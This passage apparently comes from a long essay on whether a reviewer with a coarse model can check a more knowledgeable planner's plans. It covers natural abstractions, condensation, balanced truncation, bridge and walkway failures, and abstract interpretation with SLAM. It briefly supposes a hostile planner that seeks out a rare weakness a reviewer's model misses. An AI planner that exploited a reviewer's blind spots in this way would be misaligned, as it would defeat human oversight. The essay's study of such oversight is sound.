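
Their simplest point was that the theorem does not limit the size of the surviving summary. It holds even for a chain that preserves everything, where the "summary" is as large as the system. Wentworth had written that distant parts of a system interact through a relatively low-dimensional summary, meaning one with few numbers in it. Wentworth had called this "basically proven" for worlds with local physical laws, but had noted that the question of dimension was still open. In reply to the critics, Wentworth conceded having been too excited. Intuitions from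 physics had suggested that conserved information would be low-dimensional in practice, but this was arguably not true in general.

That concession removes most of the theorem's apparent use to a reviewer. Physicists already knew the part that remains, which is that physical systems such as gases have short summaries.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the theorem describes an infinite limit. The speed of a spinning gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but not to anyone in another galaxy, where noise has erased every trace of it. Most of the things people care about are close at hand. A hospital board, for example, wants to know what will happen in its own building over the next year. In the yes-or-no game, more than half the information remained after ten players, so detail that is certain to vanish eventually can cause plenty of harm first. Wentworth agreed that the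 theory needed to cover finite distances, and said the work had turned out harder than expected.

Another objection is that the information shared between a system's parts depends on how the system is divided. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, each particle's position reveals which side the other is on. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and these two quantities appear to share no information, because the distance does not reveal the side. Wentworth replied that physics favours descriptions that keep separate places separate, which should rule out descriptions like this one. The critics were not convinced, since physicists routinely use centres of mass. A hospital raises the same difficulty, because a board could divide it by ward, by software system or by type of patient, and might find different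 information repeated across the parts.

Finally, information that exists may be impossible to use. Some cryptographic functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Their output can contain all the information in the original and still be useless to someone who needs to read it. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of information theory, which covers what a representation preserves but not how to organise it for reasoning. Wentworth fully accepted this criticism too. A planner could give a reviewer a complete description of a plan that would take far too long to understand.

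A physicist who joined the discussion raised the issue that matters most for forecasting, which is whether the quantities being tracked are enough to predict their own future. Most measurable quantities in a fluid are not, because their future also depends on many quantities that the observer hasn't measured. A few, such as density and temperature, have closed equations of motion, so their present values determine how they will change, apart from random noise. This is close to lumpability, Kemeny and Snell's condition for merging the states of a Markov chain. The physicist had not seen this condition in Wentworth's posts. Another participant, who had spoken to Wentworth, believed that the omission was deliberate and that Wentworth was after something different.

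Information that lasts is not always useful for prediction. The number of beds in a hospital barely changes from month to month, and anyone could find it in hundreds of documents. It is an excellent abstraction by Wentworth's standards, but the board can't use it to predict whether a blood test order will reach the laboratory.

### Can the reviewer find its variables in the planner's model?

Wentworth's later work with David Lorell focuses on the claim about minds. Suppose a planner and a reviewer both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of everything they might see there. Each explains the connection between the two parts with a latent variable, which neither observes directly. If the parts are two batches of rolls of the same die, the latent variable might be the die's bias. The planner and the reviewer may use very different latent variables. Wentworth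 and Lorell ask when the reviewer can be sure that its variable can be worked out from the planner's, whatever the planner's is.

An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, gives an example. Alice draws random green and purple lines on a sheet of paper. She copies the sheet, erases the purple lines from the copy and sends it to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. The green lines, written Λ below, then meet two conditions.

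Mediation means that once we know the green lines, Alice's picture tells us nothing more about Bob's:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy means that we can recover the green lines from either picture alone, here by ignoring everything purple:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because it can be measured in any region and distant regions share no other information.

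Suppose the reviewer's variable is the green lines, and the planner uses an unfamiliar variable that also accounts for everything the two pictures have in common. The green lines appear in both pictures, so the planner's variable must contain them, and the reviewer can in principle extract them from it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds for any natural latent.

They also prove that the redundancy condition is necessary to guarantee a translation. The planner might use an unwieldy variable, such as all of Alice's picture or all of Bob's, and either one trivially accounts for what the pictures share. To be sure of a translation in both cases, the reviewer needs a variable that can be read from each picture alone, as the redundancy condition requires.

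Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell work out how much the guarantee weakens. With two observed parts, the uncertainty that remains after translation is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy, all measured in bits. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair, and someone who sees only one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often, compared with 1 bit for complete ignorance. The guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows, so they suggest comparing two batches of 500 die rolls instead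 of 1,000 single rolls.

This result is more useful in practice than the Telephone Theorem because it holds at finite distances and tolerates error. It could help a reviewer check that "outage" means the same thing to both sides, since a network outage shows up in every ward. Wentworth and Lorell add that the two sides would still need to find out which words refer to natural latents.

The theorem also assumes that the two sides agree about the observations, but they often won't if the planner knows more than the reviewer. In the saved login example, a planner who knows about the login puts the risk of a breach at 60%, while the reviewer puts it at 2.18%. Because they disagree about the outcome under review, the theorem offers no guarantee in this case.

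A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* asked how the theory deals with information that exists only in a combination of parts. One example is whether an intruder has the right password. Someone who sees only the password, or only the intruder's list of guesses, can't tell whether the password is on the list. This variable therefore fails the redundancy condition, though it is the one the board most needs for its forecast.

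### Acting on the system

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem covers a gas as both observers found it, but not the effects of a chosen action. Once the gas has settled down, a thermometer in one corner of the box also gives the temperature in the opposite corner. If the plan is to heat one corner, this stops being true for a while, and the box no longer has a single temperature. To predict the plan's effects, the reviewer also needs to know that the coarse model stays correct when someone interferes. Beckers and Halpern's definitions provide a test for this.

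Learning a compact description from observations doesn't settle this either. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues that a learner under pressure to compress its data will represent real causes, but only if it sees those causes change, through experiments or natural upheavals. The argument is strongest for systems made of separate mechanisms that change one at a time, as many physical and biological systems are, and weakest where causes are hard to separate. For example, a hospital board that has watched ten years of normal operations has much better evidence about those operations than about the effects of a new records system.

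### Notebooks for answering questions

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, starts from the questions that someone wants to answer. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to write the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible.

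*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin toss picks a topic, either animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Recording each word in its own notebook takes 2 bits per word. Answering a question about two words then requires reading 4 bits, although the two words contain only 3 bits of information, because both notebooks record the topic. If the topic instead has its own notebook, tagged with all three words, the same question takes 1 bit for the topic and 1 for each word, which is the minimum.

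Eisenstat proved that any two sets of notebooks that come close enough to the minimum for every question must contain approximately the same concepts. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. Both theories also need some agreement to start from. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) describes them as trying to derive a shared stock of abstract concepts from agreement on a few variables.

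Condensation suits plan review better in one respect. Its tags show which information is relevant to which outcome, and a detail that matters to only one question still gets a notebook. For example, an administrator's password would go into a notebook tagged "Can an outsider get in?", whereas Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition would exclude it if it appeared in only one place. But someone has to know the answers before organising them, so a board that has never heard of saved logins will have no notebook about them.

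Demski also notes that the theory includes the effort of fetching notebooks but not of thinking about their contents, so a clerk could fetch a very short notebook and need an impossible amount of computation to use it. Another limitation Demski lists is that some sets of questions have no arrangement that comes near the minimum, because of the same kind of information that exists only in combinations.

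### Experiments so far

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on such theories, and experiments are scarce. In 2022 Wentworth reported trying to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but this basically did not work. Wentworth also looked for more local abstractions in an image-generating network, which went well, but had not written up either experiment.

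Kirchner's experiment is more informative. It used condensation to score different ways of breaking a small language model's internal activity into concepts. One was a sparse autoencoder, which learns features that are usually off. Another was principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. A third used random directions as a control. Each concept had a scope, the set of word positions it was about.

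On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score, and the other methods did much worse. It also scored highest on the opening words of children's stories, where its best feature picked out "once upon a time there was a". But principal component analysis scored highest when the concept to find was which of 50 words had come first. The autoencoder used its four features to recognise four individual words, each of which appeared about 2% of the time, while principal component analysis used its four to make rough divisions of the whole list. The best set of concepts evidently depends on the kind of information in the data.

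None of the methods found anything useful in random stretches of web text. Kirchner suspects that this was because the text was divided by word position, and that dividing it by grammar might work better. If so, this is a practical case of Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection about the choice of parts. Kirchner acknowledges that the experiment didn't test Eisenstat's main result, because it didn't check whether two good sets of concepts agree with each other.

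### When there is no gap between large and small

*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) proves little about everyday objects. It relies on an example that Eisenstat admits is artificial, in which each observation combines rolls of a few dice with unknown biases. Eisenstat is looking for more realistic cases to which the theory applies. Two models agree most strongly when each concept in one matches exactly one concept in the other, and this requires concepts that are well separated from one another.

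In a picture of a tree, one concept might cover the tree's overall shape and another the position of a branch. The two concepts stay separate if the branch is so small that an observer can work out the tree's shape without looking at it, but they get mixed up if the branch is a large part of the tree. In some physical systems, this mixing happens at every scale. Near a certain critical temperature, for example, a magnet contains large regions that point in one direction, with smaller islands inside them that point the other way, and the islands have the same kinds of shapes as the regions. Eisenstat finds the same difficulty in a simpler system, a random walk, which is a number that goes up or down by chance at each step, and expects a looser kind of agreement between models there, in which a small number of concepts in one model determine each concept in the other. Whether this extends to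 the magnet is an open question.

Gases are easy to summarise because molecules are so much smaller than their container. Hospitals are harder to summarise because there are patients, shifts, wards and departments between a single order and the whole building, and events at each level affect the others. The harm in Spokane began with where the software sent individual orders, and it spread because the software repeated this thousands of times.

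## Why do simplified engineering models work, and when do they fail?

Structural engineers don't track every rivet and weld to predict whether a bridge will stand. They compare a few loads with a few strengths and leave a margin for whatever they have omitted. Their record is a useful test of coarse models because nearly all structures stand and investigators closely study the ones that fall.

### Checking a hotel walkway

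The lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, had walkways that hung from the ceiling on steel rods. After two of them fell in 1981, federal investigators worked out what an engineer's check of the design should have shown. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) uses two loads. The dead load is the weight of the walkway itself, about 16,500 pounds per span according to the drawings. The live load is the weight of the people on it, for which the design allowed 100 pounds per square foot, or 24,100 pounds per span. In the design that the city approved, each connection between a beam and a rod held up half a span:

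(16,500 + 24,100) / 2 = 20,300 pounds

A safety factor is the load that would break a part divided by the load the engineer expects it to carry. The rules for steel buildings implied a factor of at least 1.67 here, so the connection should have been able to hold about 33,900 pounds.

This model leaves out many details, but most of them barely affect the result. When the investigators weighed the fallen spans, they were about 1,300 pounds heavier than the drawings implied, which adds 650 pounds to each connection, or 3% of the design load. Because a witness had seen people dancing on the walkways, the investigators also calculated that each dancing couple would add about 95 pounds to a rod, and that someone landing hard on their heels beside it would add about 265. A safety factor of 1.67 leaves 13,600 pounds to spare, enough to cover all of this and steel that is slightly weaker than it should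 be.

The safety margin protects only against the kinds of failure that the calculation includes. If a walkway can fail in a way that the engineer never considered, making it strong enough for a crowd may not help. The engineer Scheer believes that more detailed calculation would have prevented hardly any structural failures, according to *Failed Bridges* (2010), The Happy Pontist's review of Scheer's book. Engineers had either never considered the relevant possibility or done something that looks reckless in hindsight. *Analysis of Structural Failures* (Blockley, 1977) assessed 23 major accidents and found that human error of some kind was the dominant cause.

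### A limit that holds for every input

For some systems, engineers can calculate the largest effect the omitted detail could have, even if someone chooses the inputs to do harm. This is better than relying on a margin based on experience.

The method, called balanced truncation, applies to systems in which a list of internal variables *x* responds to an input *u* and produces an output *y*:

*x*′ = *Ax* + *bu*

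*y* = *cx* + *du*

Here *x*′ is the rate at which *x* changes, and *A*, *b*, *c* and *d* are fixed numbers or tables of numbers. In a heated building, *u* could be the heater's power, *y* the temperature in one room, and *x* the temperatures of all the walls, floors and furniture. A thick concrete wall stores a lot of heat and later warms the room, but a door handle barely affects the room's temperature.

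Balanced truncation is a way to calculate which parts of a model can be dropped. The engineer first replaces the original variables with combinations of them, then calculates a number for each combination, called its Hankel singular value. This number is large if inputs can easily change the combination and the combination strongly affects the output. The engineer keeps the combinations with large values and drops the rest.

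Embree, Gugercin and Reiter (2020), in *On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations*, credit the resulting guarantee to Enns, who published it in 1984. The worst-case gain error is at most twice the sum of the dropped values. Suppose a system has four variables with values 10, 3, 0.05 and 0.02, and the engineer keeps the first two:

worst-case gain error ≤ 2 × (0.05 + 0.02) = 0.14

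If the input swings steadily up and down by one unit, at any speed, the simplified model's output will eventually be wrong by at most 0.14 units. For irregular inputs, the error is at most 0.14 times the size of the input, if both are measured by squaring the signal, adding up the squares over time and taking the square root. Because the largest value is 10, some inputs produce a response at least ten times their own size, so an error of 0.14 is small. Dropping the second variable as well would raise the limit to 6.14.

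The limit can't be much tighter in general, because some systems reach it. Embree and colleagues construct one with values 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Dropping the last two variables gives a limit of 0.22, and their theorem shows that the worst-case error is exactly 0.22. A constant push produces this error.

A reviewer can rely on this bound even when the planner is hostile. The saved login in the earlier example was dangerous because a planner could seek out the rare machines that had one. Here, a planner can search every possible input and still cause at most 0.14 units of error per unit of input. The reviewer can also add this error to the simplified model's response to get a conservative bound on the real system's response. If the model's response to every input of size 1 is at most 12, the real system's response is at most 12.14.

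The guarantee depends on several assumptions that a real plan may break:

- The system is linear, so doubling the input doubles the response. A login is not linear, because a nearly correct password achieves nothing.
- The system is stable, so disturbances die away.
- The system's rules stay the same. A plan to turn up the heating changes an input, but a plan to knock down a wall changes *A*, and the engineer has to start again.
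- The system starts at rest, and the reviewer cares only about the chosen output. Someone who has to touch the door handle needs a different model.

Mathematicians have extended the method, but with weaker guarantees. *Infinite-dimensional bilinear and stochastic balanced truncation with error bounds* (2018) derives limits on the error for some systems in which inputs or random noise multiply the internal variables. It also cites an example showing that the simple limit, a fixed multiple of the dropped values, can fail in systems with random noise.

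Calculating the dropped values also requires the detailed model. Engineers who want a faster version of a detailed model already have the original. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025), for example, uses balanced truncation to shrink a type of neural network during training. But a reviewer such as a hospital board has only the coarse model, and would have to trust the vendor's calculation or find someone else who could repeat it.

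### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

Engineers usually have no such guarantee, so they rely on an operating range, the conditions in which they have tested a model and found that what it leaves out matters little. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later, was far outside that range.

Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, used deflection theory, which describes how a suspension bridge's deck and cables carry loads together. Under this theory, the weight of the deck and cables helps them resist bending, so a long, heavy bridge needs less steel to stiffen its roadway. Moisseiff had applied it successfully to the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909, and other designers followed with longer and more slender bridges.

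The state's own engineer, Clark Eldridge, had designed a bridge at Tacoma with stiffening trusses 25 feet deep, at an estimated cost of $11 million. Moisseiff replaced the trusses with solid girders 8 feet deep and offered to bring the cost down to $7 million. WSDOT's *1940 Narrows Bridge*, a history by the state's transport department, gives the proportions of this bridge and two other recent ones:

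| Bridge | Year | Main span | Girder depth to span | Width to span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate | 1937 | 4,200 ft | 1:168 | 1:47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone | 1939 | 2,300 ft | 1:209 | 1:31 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 ft | 1:350 | 1:72 |

*Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022) quotes the engineers who reviewed the plan in 1938. Three noticed that the bridge's narrowness was unprecedented but said it "should give no concern". They argued that deflection theory had proved that the only limit on narrowness was how far the deck could swing sideways before drivers became frightened. They hadn't had time to check the stresses and had full confidence in Moisseiff. A fourth reviewer, T. L. Condron, recommended widening the bridge but admitted being unqualified to check the design. Most of the review therefore used the planner's own model and could not have revealed anything the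 model left out.

Engineers using deflection theory treated wind as a steady sideways push and left out the motion it can cause in a flexible deck. Moisseiff's Tacoma Narrows Bridge was easily strong enough to resist a steady push, but it failed in a way the theory didn't cover. According to DJC's *Narrows Bridge is awesome, both times around* (1999), it was built to withstand a wind pressure of 50 pounds per square foot and broke at about 5.

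On the morning of 7 November 1940, the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was rising and falling in waves in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. At around ten o'clock it suddenly began to twist, tilting up to 45 degrees each way. About an hour later, most of the main span fell into the water. The federal inquiry's report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered, including wind. It also concluded that the usual tests of rigidity against static forces need not apply to dynamic ones. Griggs (2022) reprints the report's conclusions in a second article on the bridge.

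The leading explanation is torsional flutter. As the deck twisted, it changed the flow of air around it in a way that twisted it further. The wind supplied the energy, but the deck's motion controlled the timing of the force, so each twist could be larger than the last. A guarantee like the one for balanced truncation would not have applied, because the bridge was no longer a stable system with wind as an outside input.

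Engineers still dispute the details of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge's collapse. Many textbooks attribute it to simple resonance, in which gusts match a bridge's natural frequency. *Tacoma Bridge Failure* argues against this because the wind would have had to match that frequency implausibly closely, and because the twisting started with little change in the wind speed. Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, relay objections to von Kármán's explanation, that swirls of air forming behind the deck caused the collapse. But Griggs notes that in all the theories, the bridge's length, light weight, narrowness and shallow deck contributed.

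The reviewers therefore did not need to understand flutter to have reason for caution. The table shows that the girders were much shallower for their span than on either earlier bridge. But this rule would also cast doubt on many sound designs, since every record-breaking bridge leaves the tested range in some respect. The 1938 reviewers pointed out that the George Washington Bridge stood with no stiffening truss. It was also 106 feet wide, compared with 39 at Tacoma, and relied on its weight for stiffness. When a design is outside the tested range, engineers need to test what the model omits, which they could have done here in a wind tunnel. Frederick Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, tested a scale model of the bridge only after the real deck had started to move.

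It isn't always obvious which departure matters. Condron worried about width, but Eldridge's original design was almost as narrow, with a ratio of about 1:67. The engineers consulted for WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* think his design would have survived because its trusses were much deeper.

Builders had seen the deck moving before the bridge opened, and drivers crossed it for the thrill. Moisseiff said that two of his other recent bridges, including the Bronx-Whitestone, had moved similarly but less. Eldridge told a newspaper that a four-foot bounce was harmless because the main span was designed to rise and fall by ten feet or more as the temperature changed. He tracked only how far the deck moved, so he treated a slow seasonal movement like an oscillation that the wind could build up.

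Engineers had also seen the missing effect before. Wind destroyed or seriously damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied such failures and stiffened his bridges against them. But by the 1930s, leading designers blamed the old collapses on heavy traffic and poor workmanship.

Engineers kept using deflection theory after 1940 but refined it by adding an analysis of moving air. The US government now requires wind-tunnel tests of bridges built with federal money. The theory still predicts how the cables carry traffic, and the tests cover the effects of wind, the omission that proved important.

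### Do bridges fail every thirty years?

Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker argued in 1977 that Tacoma was part of a pattern. Henry Petroski describes their work in American Scientist (2004). They studied four large metal bridges of different types, each of which collapsed about thirty years after the one before:

| Bridge | Type | Collapse | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | Cast-iron girder | 1847 | – |
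| Tay, Scotland | Truss | 1879 | 32 |
| Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | 1907 | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, US | Suspension | 1940 | 33 |

Sibly and Walker blamed "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". Engineers developed a design method, used it successfully for years, gradually forgot its assumptions and limits, and eventually extended it too far. Past success can also sway a reviewer. The government inspector of the Dee bridge disliked its type of construction, but more or less admitted that he approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be standing safely.

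The regular timing is less convincing than it looks. Suppose that the first and last dates are fixed, and that the other two collapses could have happened at any time in the 93 years between them. The probability that all three gaps would be at least 28 years is:

(1 − 3 × 28/93)² ≈ 0.9%

The even spacing of these collapses is not strong evidence, because Sibly and Walker chose them from a much longer record of major collapses. If there were 15 comparable collapses between 1847 and 1940, they would form 105 pairs, and on average about one pair would be this evenly spaced by chance. Sibly and Walker conceded that the interval might be a coincidence.

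They suggested that it might instead reflect poor communication between one generation of engineers and the next. That could explain why a single type of bridge fails a generation after its invention, but not why a truss bridge should fail thirty years after a cast-iron girder.

Later events have not settled the matter. Two steel box girder bridges collapsed during construction in 1970, which fits the timing. But *Learning from history* describes box girders as a relatively new technology that had developed rapidly in the 1960s, so engineers had hardly had a generation to forget its limits. Petroski then predicted a major failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables attached directly to its towers. No cable-stayed bridge fell. Petroski instead counted two footbridges that swayed but stayed up, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium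 Bridge in London. Treating a temporary closure as equivalent to a collapse makes the prediction much easier to fulfil. If the pattern holds, the next major failure is due in about 2030.

The footbridges support Sibly and Walker's explanation better than their timetable. According to AISC (2006), the Millennium Bridge's designers assumed that pedestrians push down on a deck but not sideways. People also push slightly from side to side as they walk, which makes no difference on most bridges, but on the Millennium Bridge and the Solferino these sideways steps nearly matched the deck's natural rhythm. When the deck began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more. Before the Solferino opened, it had passed a test in which 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to expose this sort of problem. The investigators in Kansas City were right to ignore dancing on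 a short hotel walkway, but the same omission can matter on a different structure.

The explanation fits some of the four original cases better than others, and Tacoma is the clearest. None of the Tay bridge's spans was longer than engineers had built before. Its designer made a large error in a known load, assuming a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what the bridge may have faced. The president of the court of inquiry also called the bridge badly built and badly maintained. INSDAG attributes the Dee collapse to a very low factor of safety, so a larger margin might have prevented it. Because all four cases are failures, they can't show how dangerous it is to extend a design method. Sibly and Walker would also have needed to count the bridges that went beyond earlier experience and stood, such as the George Washington and the Forth Bridge in Scotland.

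### Two rods instead of one

The walkways in Kansas City were not unusually long or slender. They failed because of a change to one detail.

In the approved design, the fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor walkway on the same rods. Each rod ran from the ceiling through a beam under the upper walkway and down to a beam under the lower one. The nut beneath each beam supported only that beam's walkway, just as two people hanging from the same rope each support only their own weight.

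The steel fabricator found this impractical and proposed two shorter rods, one from the ceiling to the upper beam and the other from the upper beam to the lower one. The lower walkway now hung from the upper walkway, as if the second person had let go of the rope and grabbed the first person's legs. The rope would still carry the weight of two people, but the first person's hands would have to hold both of them. Likewise, the ceiling carried the same total weight as before, but the load on each connection in the upper walkway doubled.

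| Fourth-floor connection | One long rod | Two shorter rods |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20,300 lb | 40,700 lb |
| Strength expected under the building code | 33,900 lb | 68,000 lb |
| Actual strength, estimated from tests | 20,500 lb | 18,600 lb |

The original connection had only about 60% of the strength expected under the code. It could still barely hold its design load, because the first mistake had used up almost exactly the safety factor's margin. The change of rods then left the connection with less than half the strength it needed for its design load.

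The walkways stood for a year because they were rarely crowded. On 17 July 1981, about 63 people were on the two walkways, which were designed for roughly 1,200. The most heavily loaded connection was carrying about 21,400 pounds, of which 18,900 was the weight of the walkways. When one connection failed, its load passed to the others, which had no spare capacity. The collapse killed 114 people according to Hoke (2007), one more than the Bureau counted. The Bureau concluded that with the original rod design, the connections could have held everyone on the walkways that day.

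A reviewer who tracked only the number of walkways, their total weight, the size of the crowd or the load on the ceiling would have seen no difference between the two designs. But the omitted detail was not hard to model. The ordinary check of load against strength would have exposed the problem in Kansas City if anyone had applied it to that connection, whereas the reviewers' theory at Tacoma did not include the effect that destroyed the bridge.

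Hoke describes how everyone came to overlook the connection. The fabricator asked for the change by telephone, and the structural engineer agreed on condition that a written request would follow, but none did. The fabricator then passed the drawings to an outside draughtsman, who assumed that someone had already designed the connection. A technician at the engineering firm reviewed the drawings without calculating the connection's strength. The engineer in charge, who supervised about ten other engineers with six or seven projects each, put an official seal on the documents without checking every calculation.

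The firm had a rule requiring closer review of the right connections, but nobody followed it. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited*, drawings of non-redundant connections, which have no backup if they fail, were supposed to get more than a technician's check of sizes and materials.

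## Can a coarse model rule out a harm it cannot predict?

An engineer's safety margin covers only the kinds of failure the engineer has thought of. A reviewer who wants to cover more can look for a conservative bound instead of a forecast, as the Safeguarded AI programme does. This requires a model that deliberately includes everything the plan could do, along with some things it couldn't. If a harm appears nowhere in the model, the plan can't cause it. Software engineers have used such models for decades to check aircraft and operating systems, and nuclear inspectors do something similar with plutonium.

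### Describing a program too generously

Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the general theory, called abstract interpretation, in 1977. A program can have too many states to check one by one, so an analyser replaces exact values with rough descriptions, such as "positive" or "between 0 and 10". Each description must cover every value the program could produce. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation* calls an analysis sound if every conclusion drawn from the coarse model is true of the program. Ordinary testing isn't sound, because it leaves out some possible runs.

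Suppose a variable *x* lies between 0 and 10, and the program calculates *y* = *x* − *x*. An analyser that tracks only ranges subtracts one number between 0 and 10 from another. The lowest possible result is 0 − 10 and the highest is 10 − 0, so:

−10 ≤ *y* ≤ 10

If a later step would crash the program when *y* is 5, the analyser raises a false alarm. *y* is always 0, but the analyser does not track that both numbers in the subtraction are the same. Once it tracks that relation, the range shrinks to 0 and the alarm disappears. The first range was useless as a forecast of *y*, but it was correct, and it would have been enough to prove that *y* never reaches 11.

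Sometimes the missing fact is about remainders rather than size. Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges*, considers a program that divides by X + 1 − Y, which fails if Y is one more than X. If the ranges of X and Y overlap, they can't rule this out, however carefully the analyser calculates them. But if X and Y always differ by an even number, an analyser that tracks remainders can prove that the division is safe.

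An analyser that always finishes and never misses an error must sometimes raise false alarms, warning about errors that can't happen. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* traces this to mathematical results from the 1930s by Church, Gödel and Turing, which imply that no method can always tell whether a program will go wrong.

A coarse model can also merge states, as in the earlier examples of Markov chains. For exact prediction, Kemeny and Snell required all the merged states to have the same chances of moving elsewhere. A bound requires much less:

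coarse state A can move to coarse state B if any detailed state in A can move to any detailed state in B

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, illustrates this with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Their coarse model merges green and yellow into "go". Because yellow follows green, "go" can follow "go", so the model allows a light that never turns red again. The model includes everything the real light does, along with some behaviour that the real light lacks.

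### Adding the one fact that matters

A reviewer could remove false alarms by tracking more details, but this would eventually recreate the detailed model. In 2000, Clarke and colleagues automated a method, called counterexample-guided refinement, that adds only the details a particular question needs. Microsoft researchers independently developed the same idea for software in a project called SLAM.

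*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* gives an example involving a device driver, which is software that lets an operating system control a piece of hardware. Drivers use locks to stop two pieces of code from changing the same data at once, and a driver must acquire and release each lock in strict alternation. The driver in the example acquires its lock if a number *x* is greater than zero, does some work on its data, and then releases the lock if *x* is greater than zero. The analysis goes as follows:

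1. **Track only the lock.** The coarse model has one yes-or-no variable, whether the driver holds the lock. It keeps the order of the driver's steps but leaves out *x* and the data. Wherever the driver tests *x*, the model allows either result.
2. **Find a suspicious path.** The analyser searches the coarse model and finds a path that skips the first step, acquiring the lock, but still releases it at the end. This breaks the rule.
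3. **Check that path in detail.** For the real driver to follow the path, *x* would have to fail the first test and pass the second. No value of *x* can do both, so the alarm is false.
4. **Add the fact that explains why.** The analyser adds a second yes-or-no variable, whether *x* is greater than zero.
5. **Search again.** Both tests now have the same result, and no path breaks the rule. Since the model still allows everything the driver can do, the driver obeys the rule for every input.

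If the third step had found a value of *x* that worked, the analyser would have reported a real bug and the path to it. The final model can't predict whether the driver will acquire the lock on a given run, because that depends on *x*. It still rules out the mistake without tracking any of the driver's data.

Clarke and colleagues tried their version on a Fujitsu chip design with about 350 variables, which was too large for the existing checkers they tried. Their program simplified 144 of the variables, refined the model three times and found a subtle error. The program doesn't always find the smallest model that would work. They proved that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, so they used a shortcut that is usually good enough.

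This method suits a reviewer who knows less than the planner, because the reviewer needs detailed answers about only one path at a time. Suppose the hospital board in Spokane had used a model in which the new software could send an order anywhere. The model would have flagged orders going to a place that nobody checks, and the board could have asked the vendor whether that was possible. But the board would have had to start with that model, even though it would have been natural to assume that orders arrive. The vendor would also have had to answer truthfully, whereas SLAM doesn't depend on the driver's author for answers because it analyzes the driver's source code.

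### Microsoft's drivers

Microsoft had good reason to start with drivers, since bugs in them caused 85% of system crashes in Windows XP, according to *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006). The company turned SLAM into Static Driver Verifier and ran it on Windows 7 drivers late in their development, after every other tool. It still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. In a separate run, it checked 100 drivers against 80 rules in about 30 hours and gave a useful answer in more than 97% of the 8,000 checks.

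False alarms were a serious problem at first. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010), in *SLAM2*, report that a redesign cut them from 25.7% to under 4% for an older family of drivers, counting checks that ended without a useful answer as false alarms. For a newer family, the rate was under 0.05%. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* gives separate figures for wrong reports and missing answers:

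| | Older driver family | Newer driver family |
|---|---|---|
| Reported bugs that were real | 90% | 98% |
| Checks with no useful answer | 3.5% | 0.04% |

The newer drivers did better partly because Microsoft wrote the rules while it was still designing the interface these drivers use. If the rule-writers couldn't express a rule naturally, the designers tried to change the interface. A reviewer of plans could similarly refuse to consider a plan until the planner has put it in a form that is easy to check.

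The proofs have weaknesses that the percentages don't show. While building the new version, Ball and colleagues discovered that the old one sometimes left out behaviour its model should have allowed. This can cause what they call "false verification", in which the tool approves a driver that breaks a rule. They describe it as a real problem that few people acknowledge. They also compared the new version with another Microsoft analyser, Yogi, on the older drivers. The new version found 18 real bugs that Yogi missed, and Yogi found two that the new version missed. A missed bug doesn't necessarily mean a false proof, because a check can also run out of time.

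SLAM also depends on a model of everything around the driver. People write simplified stand-ins for the Windows functions that a driver calls, because SLAM can't analyse even a single program of several hundred thousand lines, and Windows is far larger. Many of these stand-ins just allow the function to either succeed or fail. If a real function does something that its stand-in doesn't allow, the proof no longer covers the real driver.

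### Flight control software

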